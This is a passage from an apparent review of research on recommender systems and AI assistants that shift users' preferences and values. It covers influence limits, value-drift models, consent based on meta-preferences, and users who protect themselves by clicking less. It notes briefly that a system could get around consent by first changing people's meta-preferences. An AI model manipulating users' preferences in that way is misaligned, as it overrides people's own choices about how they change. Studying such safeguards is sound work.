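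The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the limits. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention may suit some settings, while an educational system might use a human tutor as its baseline. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction, because the limit could then block help. They leave the baseline, the distance measure and both limits for others to choose. A company making these choices itself could pick a baseline close to what it already does, so hardly any of its influence would count.

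Keeping people close to their past selves has its own cost, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine with a mathematical model of AI assistants. In each round, a person's values move a share w of the way towards those that suit her circumstances. The assistant pulls them a share α of the way towards its record of her values, and the record moves a share λ of the way towards her actual values. If circumstances change steadily by v per round, and we leave out random changes and differences between neighbours, these rules imply that her values eventually trail her circumstances by

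(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, she trails five times as far behind as she would without the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people's values change, to avoid locking in old ones. A higher λ shortens the delay, but an assistant that updates its record quickly will also soon treat a change it caused as the person's own. The model can't show whether adaptation is good, because it assumes that some set of values is best for each set of circumstances.

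### Asking people how they want to change

The objectives and constraints described so far treat a change in preferences the same way whether or not the person wanted it. Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender should learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish she liked them. People may also care how their preferences change, and may accept a change that follows from their own study but not one that a company engineered.

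If the viewer says she would like to enjoy A more, the A plan may be right for her even though it scores lower by her initial taste. Scores for individual videos can't represent this wish. Carroll and colleagues recognize a similar gap in DR-MDPs, where a reward function can favour influence only indirectly. They suggest letting people's reward functions also evaluate changes of taste.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask for consent before showing something that would change a person's preferences. They compare this to film classifications, which warn viewers about content. A recommender could also show people the preferences it has inferred for them. Someone whose history suggests a love of 1970s musicals could then reject that inference, and the system would treat those past choices as an anomaly.

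They admit that a system could get around consent by first changing people's meta-preferences, and they don't know how easy this would be. Their partial answer is that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish.

Consent also depends on the predictions being right, because a viewer who agrees to a small change in her taste has not agreed to a large one. In the 2022 experiment, the learned model was least accurate about the recommender that changed tastes the most, which is where an informed answer would matter most. Asking about every item would be tiresome, so a service would probably have to ask about broad directions of change, which makes it harder to say what someone has agreed to.

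### When users limit their own drift

People can also protect themselves by clicking less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a user who starts with an "innate" opinion and tracks how far her current opinion has moved from it. If she clicks on a recommendation, her next opinion is a weighted average of her innate opinion, her friends' opinions and the recommendation. If she doesn't click, the average leaves out the recommendation.

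She clicks with some probability, and divides that probability by a fixed number whenever her opinion is too far from where it started. Suppose she has no friends on the service, so her own last opinion replaces theirs in the average. Her innate opinion is 0, the service always recommends 1, and the weights are 0.4 for her innate opinion, 0.4 for her last opinion and 0.2 for the recommendation. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at 1/3. If she then stops clicking, her opinion halves every round and moves back toward 0. Starting from 0, two clicks in a row take her opinion to 0.28, so with a tolerance of 0.25 she starts clicking less often.

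Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would take a user beyond her tolerance, her probability of clicking falls to zero in the long run. The policy lets her lower the probability but never raise it, so each time she exceeds her tolerance she clicks less from then on, even after her opinion has recovered. She might lose less under a rule that let her click more again after a recovery, but this theorem would not cover it.

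Whether the protection is worth losing the content depends on her priorities. Let λ be the weight she gives to her average reward from content and 1 − λ the weight she gives to avoiding drift. If each click is worth 1, clicking every time gives her λ − (1 − λ)/3 in the long run, and the cautious policy gives her 0. She should be cautious only if λ is below 1/4. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh show that if she gives content a low enough weight, the cautious policy can also be better over a limited period, before she has stopped clicking altogether.

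Her friends' influence weakens the protection. Suppose her friends also started at 0 but click on everything, and their opinions replace her own last opinion in the average. They settle at 1/3, so she settles at 1/6 even if she never clicks. The policy then halves her drift instead of removing it.

She also has to notice that she is drifting, which may be hard when the change is gradual and feels like her own. The model assumes that her innate opinion always pulls her back. If exposure has permanently changed what she wants, as in the example with A and B videos, clicking less can prevent further change but won't restore her old taste.

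### Testing safeguards on people

None of these papers tests a safeguard on real users. Carroll and colleagues tested the shift penalty on simulated users, and Mollabagher and Naghizadeh ran numerical simulations of their own model. The 2024 comparison of objectives uses small constructed examples. Neither Ashton and Franklin nor Kanwal and Tran report any experiments.

Carroll and colleagues chose simulation partly because nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly, so the estimates can't be checked against true values. A randomized trial like the one suggested earlier for advertisements could avoid some of this difficulty. Volunteers would use the usual recommender, a penalized one or a random feed for several months, and then all choose from the same selection. Differences in their choices would show whether the learned model had correctly predicted each recommender's effect on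 tastes. To find out whether people welcomed the changes, the researchers would have to ask them at the start how they hoped their tastes would develop, and compare the answers with what happened.
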